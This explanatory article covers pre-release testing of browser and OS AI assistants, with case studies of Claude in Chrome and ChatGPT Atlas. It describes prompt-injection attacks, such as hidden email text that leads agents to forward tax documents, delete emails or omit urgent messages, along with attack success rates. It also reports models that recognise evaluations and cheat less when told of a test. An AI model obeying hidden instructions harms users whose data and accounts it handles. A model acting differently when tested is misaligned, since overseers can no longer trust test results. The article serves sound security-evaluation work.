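# How AI assistants in phones, browsers and operating systems are tested before release

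## What is tested, and the steps to release

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and, increasingly, acts in the user's apps and accounts. Early assistants replied to typed questions and pasted text in a chat window. Technology companies have since added assistants to software that people keep open all day. Google put Gemini into Chrome and Android, Microsoft put Copilot into Windows, and OpenAI and Perplexity released their own browsers, ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, with an assistant built in. Many of these products are browser agents, which read web pages and click, type and navigate for the user.

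Moving an assistant out of the chat window changes what a developer has to test. A bad answer in a chat window is only text, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. In an example from the University of Washington, a browser agent planning a holiday opens tabs to research routes and restaurants, makes the reservations and adds events to the user's calendar. Along the way it reads pages that strangers wrote, and it works inside the user's own accounts. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that people do their banking and read their medical records in a browser, and that an agent there gets the same data and logins.

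Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* describes a study of eight browser agents. Seven ran the language model off the user's device, so they sent detailed information about each page visited, and about the state of the browser, to the provider's servers. The researchers found 30 vulnerabilities in all, with at least one in every product.

### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

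Developers worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and an unread email from a shop contains an instruction to put the shop's sale at the top of the summary. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the assistant can read it but the user can't see it. If the assistant follows it, the only harm is a summary that starts with the sale. The same technique can do more serious damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical email that gets the assistant to forward tax documents to the attacker.

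*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the weakness as an old one in computing. The developer's trusted instructions and the stranger's email generally go into the model as one input, with no clear separation between them. Developers can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters that look for them, but both methods work only some of the time. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved.

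Victims may not notice an attack, either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which an attack counted only if the assistant's final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an ordinary-looking summary.

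Browsers already have a strong defence against one website stealing from another, called the same-origin policy, which stops a website from reading another website's data. An origin is roughly a site's address, made up of the protocol, domain name and port number. A script on a recipe site can read and change the recipe page, but the browser blocks it from reading webmail open in the next tab. Without this rule, any page could read the bank balance of a visitor who was logged in to their bank.

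A browser agent can get round the same-origin policy without breaking it, because it reads both the recipe page and the webmail on the user's behalf and can carry text from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with agents and found that they differ widely in what the agent may read and interact with. The University of Washington reported that four of the seven left ways round the policy, and that the researchers carried out a proof-of-concept attack, with no real victims, on one of the four. The paper explains that, once a prompt injection has succeeded, a malicious site can use the agent in the least restrictive browsers to steal content from other sites.

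With AI agents, a protection that used to be a fixed rule depends on how often a language model falls for a trick. Trail of Bits advises developers to extend the same-origin policy to the agents themselves, which would bring back a fixed rule. It would also make the agents less useful, because they couldn't, for example, move a flight time from an email to a calendar.

### Security testing and safety testing

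Security testers look for ways an outsider could take control of the assistant. Safety testers look for harm the assistant does to its own user, or helps its user do to other people. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for the user. It went through both kinds of testing, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a good example of each.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was working on during that session, and to impersonate the user on other sites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

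In the safety example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, began trying in May 2025 to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a classifier, a permission rule or a request for confirmation. These tests concerned users who might want help making a weapon, rather than attacks hidden in emails. UK AISI found and detailed more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers.

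Safety testing also covers harm an assistant can cause without an attacker, such as when it ignores a warning and hurts its user. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. A good result in one kind of safety testing is weak evidence of a good result in another. For example, a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still wrongly forward a user's tax documents.

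### From internal use to updates

Most companies release a product in stages, giving it to a small group first and widening access as they fix problems. The order below is typical, but the steps overlap and companies skip some of them.

Employees test the assistant first by using it for their own work. They find everyday faults, such as misread pages, tasks abandoned halfway, and confirmation requests so frequent that people stop reading them. But employees are a poor sample of the public because they know how the product should behave, they often use similar machines and accounts, and hardly anyone is attacking them through it. Monitoring internal use is one of several methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), along with fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

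Red teaming means using people or software to attack one's own product and find its weaknesses. Developers disagree about which works better. Anthropic writes that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, while OpenAI reported that its automated attacker for Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Both could easily be right about their own teams and tools, which is a decent argument for using people and software together. Neither method can show that no attack exists, because a red team has limited time and an in-house team tends to share the developer's assumptions about where the weak points are.

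Outside testers bring different assumptions. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed experts in both conventional hacking and language models. How much outsiders find depends heavily on the access the company gives them. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says this access let the institute find failures that real attackers would have had far more trouble finding. Outside safety red teaming can also be much smaller. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent before launch, and that 16 attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Some outside testing comes after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red teaming on the released product.

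In a limited preview, a small group of customers uses the assistant on real websites with real accounts. Previews expose problems missing from test environments, such as broken pages, odd login screens and requests the company didn't anticipate. They are a much weaker test of security, because criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product with a thousand users. If no attacks appear during a preview, that may only mean that nobody tried. A beta opens the product to many more people while the company still warns that it is unfinished. Anthropic, for instance, moved its Chrome extension from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers. A beta covers a wider range of devices, languages and linked accounts, and may attract the first real attackers.

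General availability is the point at which a company offers a product to all its intended customers, no longer as a preview or beta. Failures too rare to show up among thousands of people start to appear among millions, and the larger number of users makes the product a more attractive target for attackers. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. For as long as it runs, the company can benefit from skills its own staff lack. But researchers focus on flaws that earn rewards, so a flaw outside the programme's rules may get little attention, and the company does not hear about flaws that the finder keeps secret or sells elsewhere.

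Updates deliver fixes to users. In December 2025, OpenAI told Atlas users that they already had a newly trained model, which it had built after its own testing uncovered a new class of attacks. An update also replaces the version that was tested. A new model can have new weaknesses, and the earlier results no longer describe the product people are using.

### Attack success rate

Testers usually measure resistance to prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. In a contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

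Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers counted the same thing. The contest's rate was the share of single attempts that succeeded. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker (a tester that changes its attack after seeing how the defence responds) and allowed it 100 attempts in each test environment. It said the resulting rate of about 1% was still a "meaningful risk". An average rate also doesn't show how harmful each attack was. CAISI tried five attacks, with an average success rate of 57%. One made the agent send an innocuous email, while another made it download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

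Small rates behave in ways that surprise people, and three short calculations help. Take an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, and an attacker who tries it 100 times. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so if the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share causes. Suppose the 1% comes from one user in a hundred whose settings always let the attack through, while everyone else's always block it. Trying 100 times on the same user then leaves the chance of success at 1%. CAISI's figures show a milder version of this effect. Repeating each of its five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, but if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Some of the tasks were much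 harder to trigger than others, and repetition helps little with the harder ones. Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from each failure and so have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The 63% is therefore a rough guide, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

The second calculation covers a test in which a company runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be 1%, though the chance of seeing no successes would then be only 0.99^300, or about 5%. A statistical shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n after n trials with no successes, which is 1% for 300 trials. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials with no successes. The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

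For the third, if 10 million people use an assistant, each meets one attack, and 0.3% of attacks succeed, then 10,000,000 × 0.003 = 30,000 attacks succeed. That rate is lower than any model's in the contest above. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in the 300-trial test is 0.997^300, or about 41%, so a company could easily find nothing wrong and release the product.

That multiplication rests on a weak assumption, that each user meets one attack as good as those in the test. Contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as a forecast of how often attacks succeed in the world. Estimating the number of victims also requires knowing how many attacks people meet, which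 no test before release can measure.

### Why a test result may not carry over to use

Fixed sets of attacks become less informative over time, because developers train against them and scores improve while attackers switch to new ones. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest attack in an existing public test set succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time on held-back tasks. The new attacks were written for a simulated office but also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments. The model is long out of date and these percentages don't measure the security of current products, but a low score against last year's attacks is still weak evidence that a product is secure. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have since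 beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

Testers also can't try every combination of apps. An assistant that connects to 20 services has 190 possible pairs of them and 1,140 possible sets of three, even without counting settings or versions. A link between just two products can create a risk. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI launched in February 2025 for long research tasks, could connect to users' Gmail accounts. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw that could have let attackers extract data from those accounts, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). OpenAI patched it. The CAISI attack on ChatGPT Agent also depended on a combination, in this case of flaws that looked harmless separately.

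The newest difficulty is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published findings from its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level in a few months, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety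 tests*.

Testers can't count on a model's output to show that it has recognized a test. In UK AISI tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, which is harder to establish. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 (a developer's published report on how it tested a model or product and what it found) linked awareness of a test to a choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

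Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one added line, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result deserves some caution, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and tested a single task and a single prompt change, the most telling one from an earlier post. It appears to differ from Hsu and Arnesen's finding, but the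 added line described what the test measured as well as announcing a test. If the description caused the change, the two results fit together fairly well.

These experiments dealt with cheating, warnings and restrictions, not hostile emails, so they aren't direct evidence about prompt injection. Still, a test inbox with six messages, made-up names and one very strange request is fairly easy to recognise, and a model that recognises it can also identify its purpose. Attacks could then succeed less often in the test than they would in a real, cluttered inbox. Realistic test environments would help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't remain the main means of control, and that more of the work has to move to staged deployment, live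 monitoring and incident handling. For a browser assistant, this means developers would find some flaws while people are already using it with their own email and bank accounts.

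## Claude in Chrome: a year between pilot and general release

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The user types a task into a side panel, and Claude reads the open page, clicks links, fills in forms and moves between tabs, with access to any site where the user is already logged in. Anthropic released it in stages between August 2025 and August 2026 and published attack success rates for the pilot, the beta and the general release. The most useful comparison comes from Anthropic's later retest of an older version of its defences with better attacks.

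### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 August 2025. It was open to 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who didn't use their computers for anything safety-critical.

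Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports red teaming with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, Claude was working through an inbox that contained an email disguised as a security notice from the user's employer, and it deleted the user's emails without asking.

In the pilot version, users could grant or withdraw access site by site, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. It also rewrote the general instructions that Claude receives before any task, and had begun testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. With the new safeguards on, the attack success rate fell to 11.2%.

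Anthropic ran all of these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude mostly works without asking for approval, so the 11.2% figure applies when the user isn't checking anything. A careful user who approved each step would presumably have stopped some of the attacks, but Anthropic published no figure for that. SiliconANGLE pointed out, however, that computer users get into the habit of dismissing confirmation prompts when they see too many.

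A separate set of four attack types hid instructions where only an agent was likely to notice them, such as invisible form fields, the page's address or the title of a tab. The new safeguards cut the success rate on that set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't say how many trials the 0% was based on.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. That standard would rule out every browser agent, since none is immune to attack, as Anthropic wrote three months later. But Willison was right about the number, because an attacker who reached ten unsupervised agents with attacks as good as Anthropic's could expect to succeed about once. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping the pilot small, and said it wanted the percentages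 "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta. By then it was testing with an adaptive attacker, which had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of the attacks its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, encountered succeeded against it without safeguards, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Three other Claude models ended up between 1.9% and 2.4%.

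Anthropic also tested the pilot's original safeguards against the new attacker. In August they had halved the attack success rate, but in November they reduced it only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 10.7% for the older Sonnet 4. The safeguards' measured effect depended heavily on which attacks Anthropic used.

On 18 December 2025, less than four months after the pilot began, Anthropic opened the extension to Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers. Anyone with a paid plan could now install it unless their employer had disabled it. Over the next eight months, Anthropic changed the product and its tests much more than it changed who had access.

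### What changed at general release

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the release to every paid plan in August 2026. Those customers already had access, so the bigger change was how much Claude does on its own. Claude now approves its own actions when a classifier judges them safe, and stops only when the classifier does not. During the pilot, users had to opt in to any similar autonomy.

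Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists automatic approval as the default wherever the side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. This default covers the Max, Ultra and Team plans. Pro is to follow within weeks, and Enterprise once an administrator allows it. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves. The same page describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser", which seems to conflict with general availability.

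Anthropic also relaxed its rule on financial sites. It blocked them during the pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before opening one. Adult sites and known piracy sites remain off limits, and Anthropic prohibits Claude from trading shares or getting past captchas.

Anthropic advertises the extension for some of the same uses it advises against. The announcement recommends it for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, which often have no other way to connect to Claude. The help page strongly advises against using it on work accounts with sensitive company data, or for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. Many internal dashboards contain sensitive company data, so a business that followed this advice strictly would lose much of what the announcement offers. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including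 purchases and messages.

### How the safeguards work

In the announcement's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to their emails. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to an attacker. Four safeguards are meant to prevent Claude from doing so.

Site permissions apply before Claude reads anything. If the user hasn't given Claude access to their webmail, an instruction hidden in an email never reaches it. Companies can also limit Claude to a list of approved domains. A permission is a fixed rule, so an attacker can't override it by manipulating the model. But it doesn't block a malicious message inside a site the user has allowed, and a user who wants help with email has to allow the webmail site.

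When Claude opens the message, or any web page, it sends the browser software a request, known as a tool call, and gets the content back as a tool result. A probe scans that result for signs of a prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes probes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the model as it processes the text. When a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The hidden instruction stays in the text Claude reads, so a model that ignores the warning can still follow it.

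How Claude responds to a prompt injection depends largely on its training. Anthropic keeps a library of prompt injections collected from its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. During training, Claude encounters similar attacks in simulated web pages and is rewarded for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic adds attacks that beat a current model to the library and uses them to train later models and safeguards. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to find an attack before Anthropic can train against it.

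If all of this fails and Claude tries to forward the emails, a separate classifier should block it. Before each action runs, the classifier compares it with the user's original request, and forwarding an inbox has nothing to do with drafting replies. "Auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same mechanism. The classifier may look at Claude's most recent picture of the page, which Anthropic may then store.

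An action classifier is a good defence when an assistant suddenly does something unrelated to its task, but it should be less effective against an attack that stays close to the task. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a supplier and hidden text changes what the reply promises, sending the reply still matches the user's request. Some attacks hardly need an action, such as one that makes Claude leave an urgent email out of a summary.

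Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the probes and the classifier reinforce each other because the probes check inputs and the classifier checks outputs. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But their mistakes could easily be related. A hidden instruction that reads like normal office correspondence might not trigger the probes, and might lead to an action ordinary enough to get past the classifier too. In the worst case, one attack in ten would still get through. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 give only a combined figure, so they don't show how independent the two layers are.

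### Retiring a test that no longer found failures

Anthropic retired the browser test it had first developed for the pilot because, by the summer of 2026, none of the test's attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time. This was true even with the probes and classifiers switched off. When every model scores zero, a test can't show which model is safer or whether a new safeguard helps.

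Anthropic had already dropped the security company Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark for much the same reason. Its replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. The tests covered models using tools, writing code and operating computers, so the results are limited evidence about the Chrome extension in particular.

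For the new browser test, professional red teamers looked for new attacks in more complicated web environments. Anthropic selected 129 environments and did not use them to train the models it was testing. Each attack gets ten attempts per environment, and a program inside the environment checks whether it worked. The results first appeared in the Opus 4.8 system card, dated 28 May 2026. Opus 4.8 had scored close to zero on the previous browser test. On the new one, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with no safeguards and with "thinking" on (a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts), compared with 0.5% with safeguards.

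Anthropic also counted the environments in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.8, that was 62.8% without safeguards and 3.9% with them. Without safeguards, the successes were concentrated in certain environments. If each attempt had had an independent 31.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in almost 98% of environments. Instead, all ten failed in more than a third of them, and about half of the attempts succeeded in the rest, so an attacker who found a vulnerable environment would not need many attempts.

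Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, shows the same jump between tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on its results, records one success out of 148 (0.68%) on the older browser test without safeguards. On the new test, attacks succeeded at least once in 14.0% of environments.

The table gives the main browser results in order. Each row except the pilot is for a named model, and all the 2026 rows show results with thinking on.

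| Test | Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Opus 4.8, with May 2026 safeguards | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Opus 4.8, with auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |
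| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Mythos 5, with auto mode | 29.7% | 0% |
| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Opus 5, with auto mode | 3.7% | 0% |
| 2026, red teamers' attacks | Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0.93% | 0% |

### From 1.4% to 16.7%

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. In the 2026 announcement it reported 16.7% for the same model with the strongest safeguards available in November. The second rate is about twelve times the first, although the defences should be much the same.

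The two measurements differ in their grading and thinking settings as well as their attacks. Anthropic had lost access to the model that graded the November results and moved to stricter grading with fewer false alarms, which should have lowered the rate and so can't explain the rise. Anthropic also ran the November test with thinking off and the later ones with thinking on, because users can't switch it off in Fable 5. In the Opus 4.8 system card, thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.7 with safeguards from 1.4% to 4.2% and roughly doubled the rate against Sonnet 4.6. But even tripling the rate against Opus 4.5 would only raise it from 1.4% to about 4%, so better attacks probably account for most of the difference.

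A little arithmetic shows where the damage occurred. Without safeguards, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, so the model alone did about 2.2 times worse. The safeguards did worse still. In November they had let through 1.4/8.0 of the successful attacks, or about 18%. In the new test they let through 16.7/17.6, or about 95%. That is a factor of 5.4, and

2.2 × 5.4 ≈ 12.

The November 2025 probes could recognise attacks from that month, but they were nearly useless against the attacks that professional red teamers devised later.

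By the end of December 2025 every paid plan had access to the beta, and the published rate was 1.4%. That was the share of attacks in one particular collection that worked, not the chance that any attack would work on the product, and a better collection already existed or soon would. An attacker as good as those red teamers could have beaten the same defences about one time in six, at least when nobody was checking Claude's actions. That doesn't mean anyone did. Perhaps no criminal had attacks that good, and Anthropic updated its models and safeguards during the following months.

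The same applies to every other published rate, including the low ones from 2026. It would be wrong to multiply them all by twelve, because the next set of attacks might be only slightly better than the last, or much better, and a rate of 0% would stay at 0%.

Anthropic deserves credit for including Opus 4.5 in the 2026 comparison. If it hadn't, nobody outside the company would have known how much less effective the old safeguards had become. The result also makes Anthropic's improvements more believable, because a test that produced 16.7% for the company's own product is clearly not rigged to produce zeros.

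### What is behind the zeros

With probes and the action classifier running, no attack in the new test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios according to Anthropic's manual check. The technology news site The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks comes from 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 environments, and doesn't show that the true rate is zero. By the rule of three, the true rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.23%. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but ten attempts at the same trick on the same page are closer to one trial than to ten. Counting environments instead gives an upper limit of 3/129, or 2.3%, which would be about one kind of attack in 43. The help page's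 figure of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 matches a single success in 1,290 attempts, so it is less precise than it looks.

Models with identical scores can also differ widely once safeguards are removed: Sonnet 5 fell for 0.93% of attempts, Opus 5 for 3.7% and Mythos 5 for 29.7%. The Mythos 5 result matters for ordinary users because Anthropic wrote, when it assessed the pair, that its agentic safety results for Mythos 5 hold "by extension" for Fable 5. So the model behind Fable 5's 0.3% would probably obey nearly three in ten of these attacks without safeguards. Mythos Preview, the older model, fell for 5.9% on the same test, so more capable models aren't automatically harder to fool.

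Fable 5 depends almost entirely on the safeguards to resist attacks, while Sonnet 5 depends on them very little. This makes no difference to users as long as the safeguards work. But if a new kind of attack gets past them, as happened with the November safeguards, Sonnet 5 is still fairly resistant and Fable 5 is much less so. A company choosing a model for its staff would want to know the rates with and without safeguards, but Anthropic's announcement gives only the rate with safeguards for Fable 5 on the new test.

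Another problem is that the red teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against its other models. Anthropic acknowledges that this may miss weaknesses specific to a newer model. A criminal targeting the extension today would try attacks on the current product, with all its safeguards on, and keep whatever worked.

Tests on other kinds of agent give some idea of the difference this can make. In one, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Claude operated a computer through its screen. Safeguards lowered the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, a far smaller cut than in the browser. Shade succeeded on seven of the 14 tasks without safeguards and eight with them, a difference due to chance. The probes may work better on web pages than on screenshots of a desktop, or they may look better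 in the browser because the attacks there could not adjust to them. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Opus 5 did much better in this test too. Shade succeeded on only one of the 14 tasks, with or without probes.

Anthropic has also had people attack its models live. In May 2026 it reported on a one-week bug bounty, run with Gray Swan, in which expert red teamers competed for prizes across 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8's results fell between those of Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models ran without the probes and other product defences, so the contest didn't test the part of the system that Fable 5 depends on most. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card on 24 July, it was still setting up the bounty for that model.

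In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, outside researchers describe a proof-of-concept attack on the product that began with a prompt injection hidden in an email and ended with full takeover of accounts on multiple platforms. The action classifier has also drawn attention. In "Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode", Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was putting "a great deal of faith" in auto mode to protect users of Claude Code.

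For the browser extension, Anthropic published a low attack success rate but not how often the classifier blocks or interrupts legitimate actions. Readers need both figures to judge automatic approval, because a classifier that blocked every action would score 0% and make the product unusable. Anthropic does weigh this tradeoff. In the coding tests, Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.7, and the company defended the result as a better balance between resistance and false alarms.

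Comparisons within a single test are the most reliable evidence here. In the same 129 environments, without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. That is a large improvement, even if the attacks were a little out of date, and it took Anthropic about two months.

The models have changed again since the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison, which is a separate problem from prompt injection. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 0.3% figure from the general release is for Fable 5, and results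 varied so much between Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 that there is no good reason to assume it holds for later models.

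## ChatGPT Atlas: automated attack testing before and after launch

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI released it worldwide for Mac on 21 October 2025, on every consumer plan, including the free one. The same day, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got a preview of "agent mode", which lets ChatGPT operate the browser. Two months earlier, Anthropic had started its Chrome extension with 1,000 people. OpenAI relied more on red teaming before launch and quick repairs afterwards. In December it described its main tool for finding flaws to repair, a language model trained to attack Atlas.

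### The launch

In agent mode, a user could give ChatGPT a recipe and have it find a grocery shop, fill a basket and order the ingredients. It could also read a team's old documents and write a brief from them. It worked in the user's own browser, normally with their logins.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps and files on the computer. The release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, add that the agent had no access to saved passwords or autofill data. OpenAI designed it to pause on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, unless the user was watching. Users could also run the agent in a logged-out mode, in which it could not enter their accounts without specific approval.

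As evidence of testing, OpenAI cited "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" and pointed to the July system card for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many attacks its testers had tried on Atlas itself or how many had worked. It warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and built systems to detect and block attacks. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and resources into it.

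In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) went through the statement point by point. He liked the logged-out mode. He also liked the plan for rapid response, because a company that can monitor all its users can spot a new attack and block it for everyone. But he didn't think safeguards that usually work were a credible solution. In application security "99% is a failing grade", he wrote, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. He also tested the feature that should pause the agent, on GitHub and on a banking site, and both times the agent kept working while he was in another application. Two sites are a very small test, but OpenAI had given banks as an example of where the feature would work.

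Stuckey advised people to use logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". That is reasonable for a supermarket's site but, like Anthropic's site permissions, it does little to protect against a malicious message in webmail.

### What researchers found in the first weeks

*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) described a demonstration from Atlas's first two days. While the agent clicked around a web page, the page could replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without noticing. On 28 October OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard, a fix that doesn't depend on the model recognising a trick.

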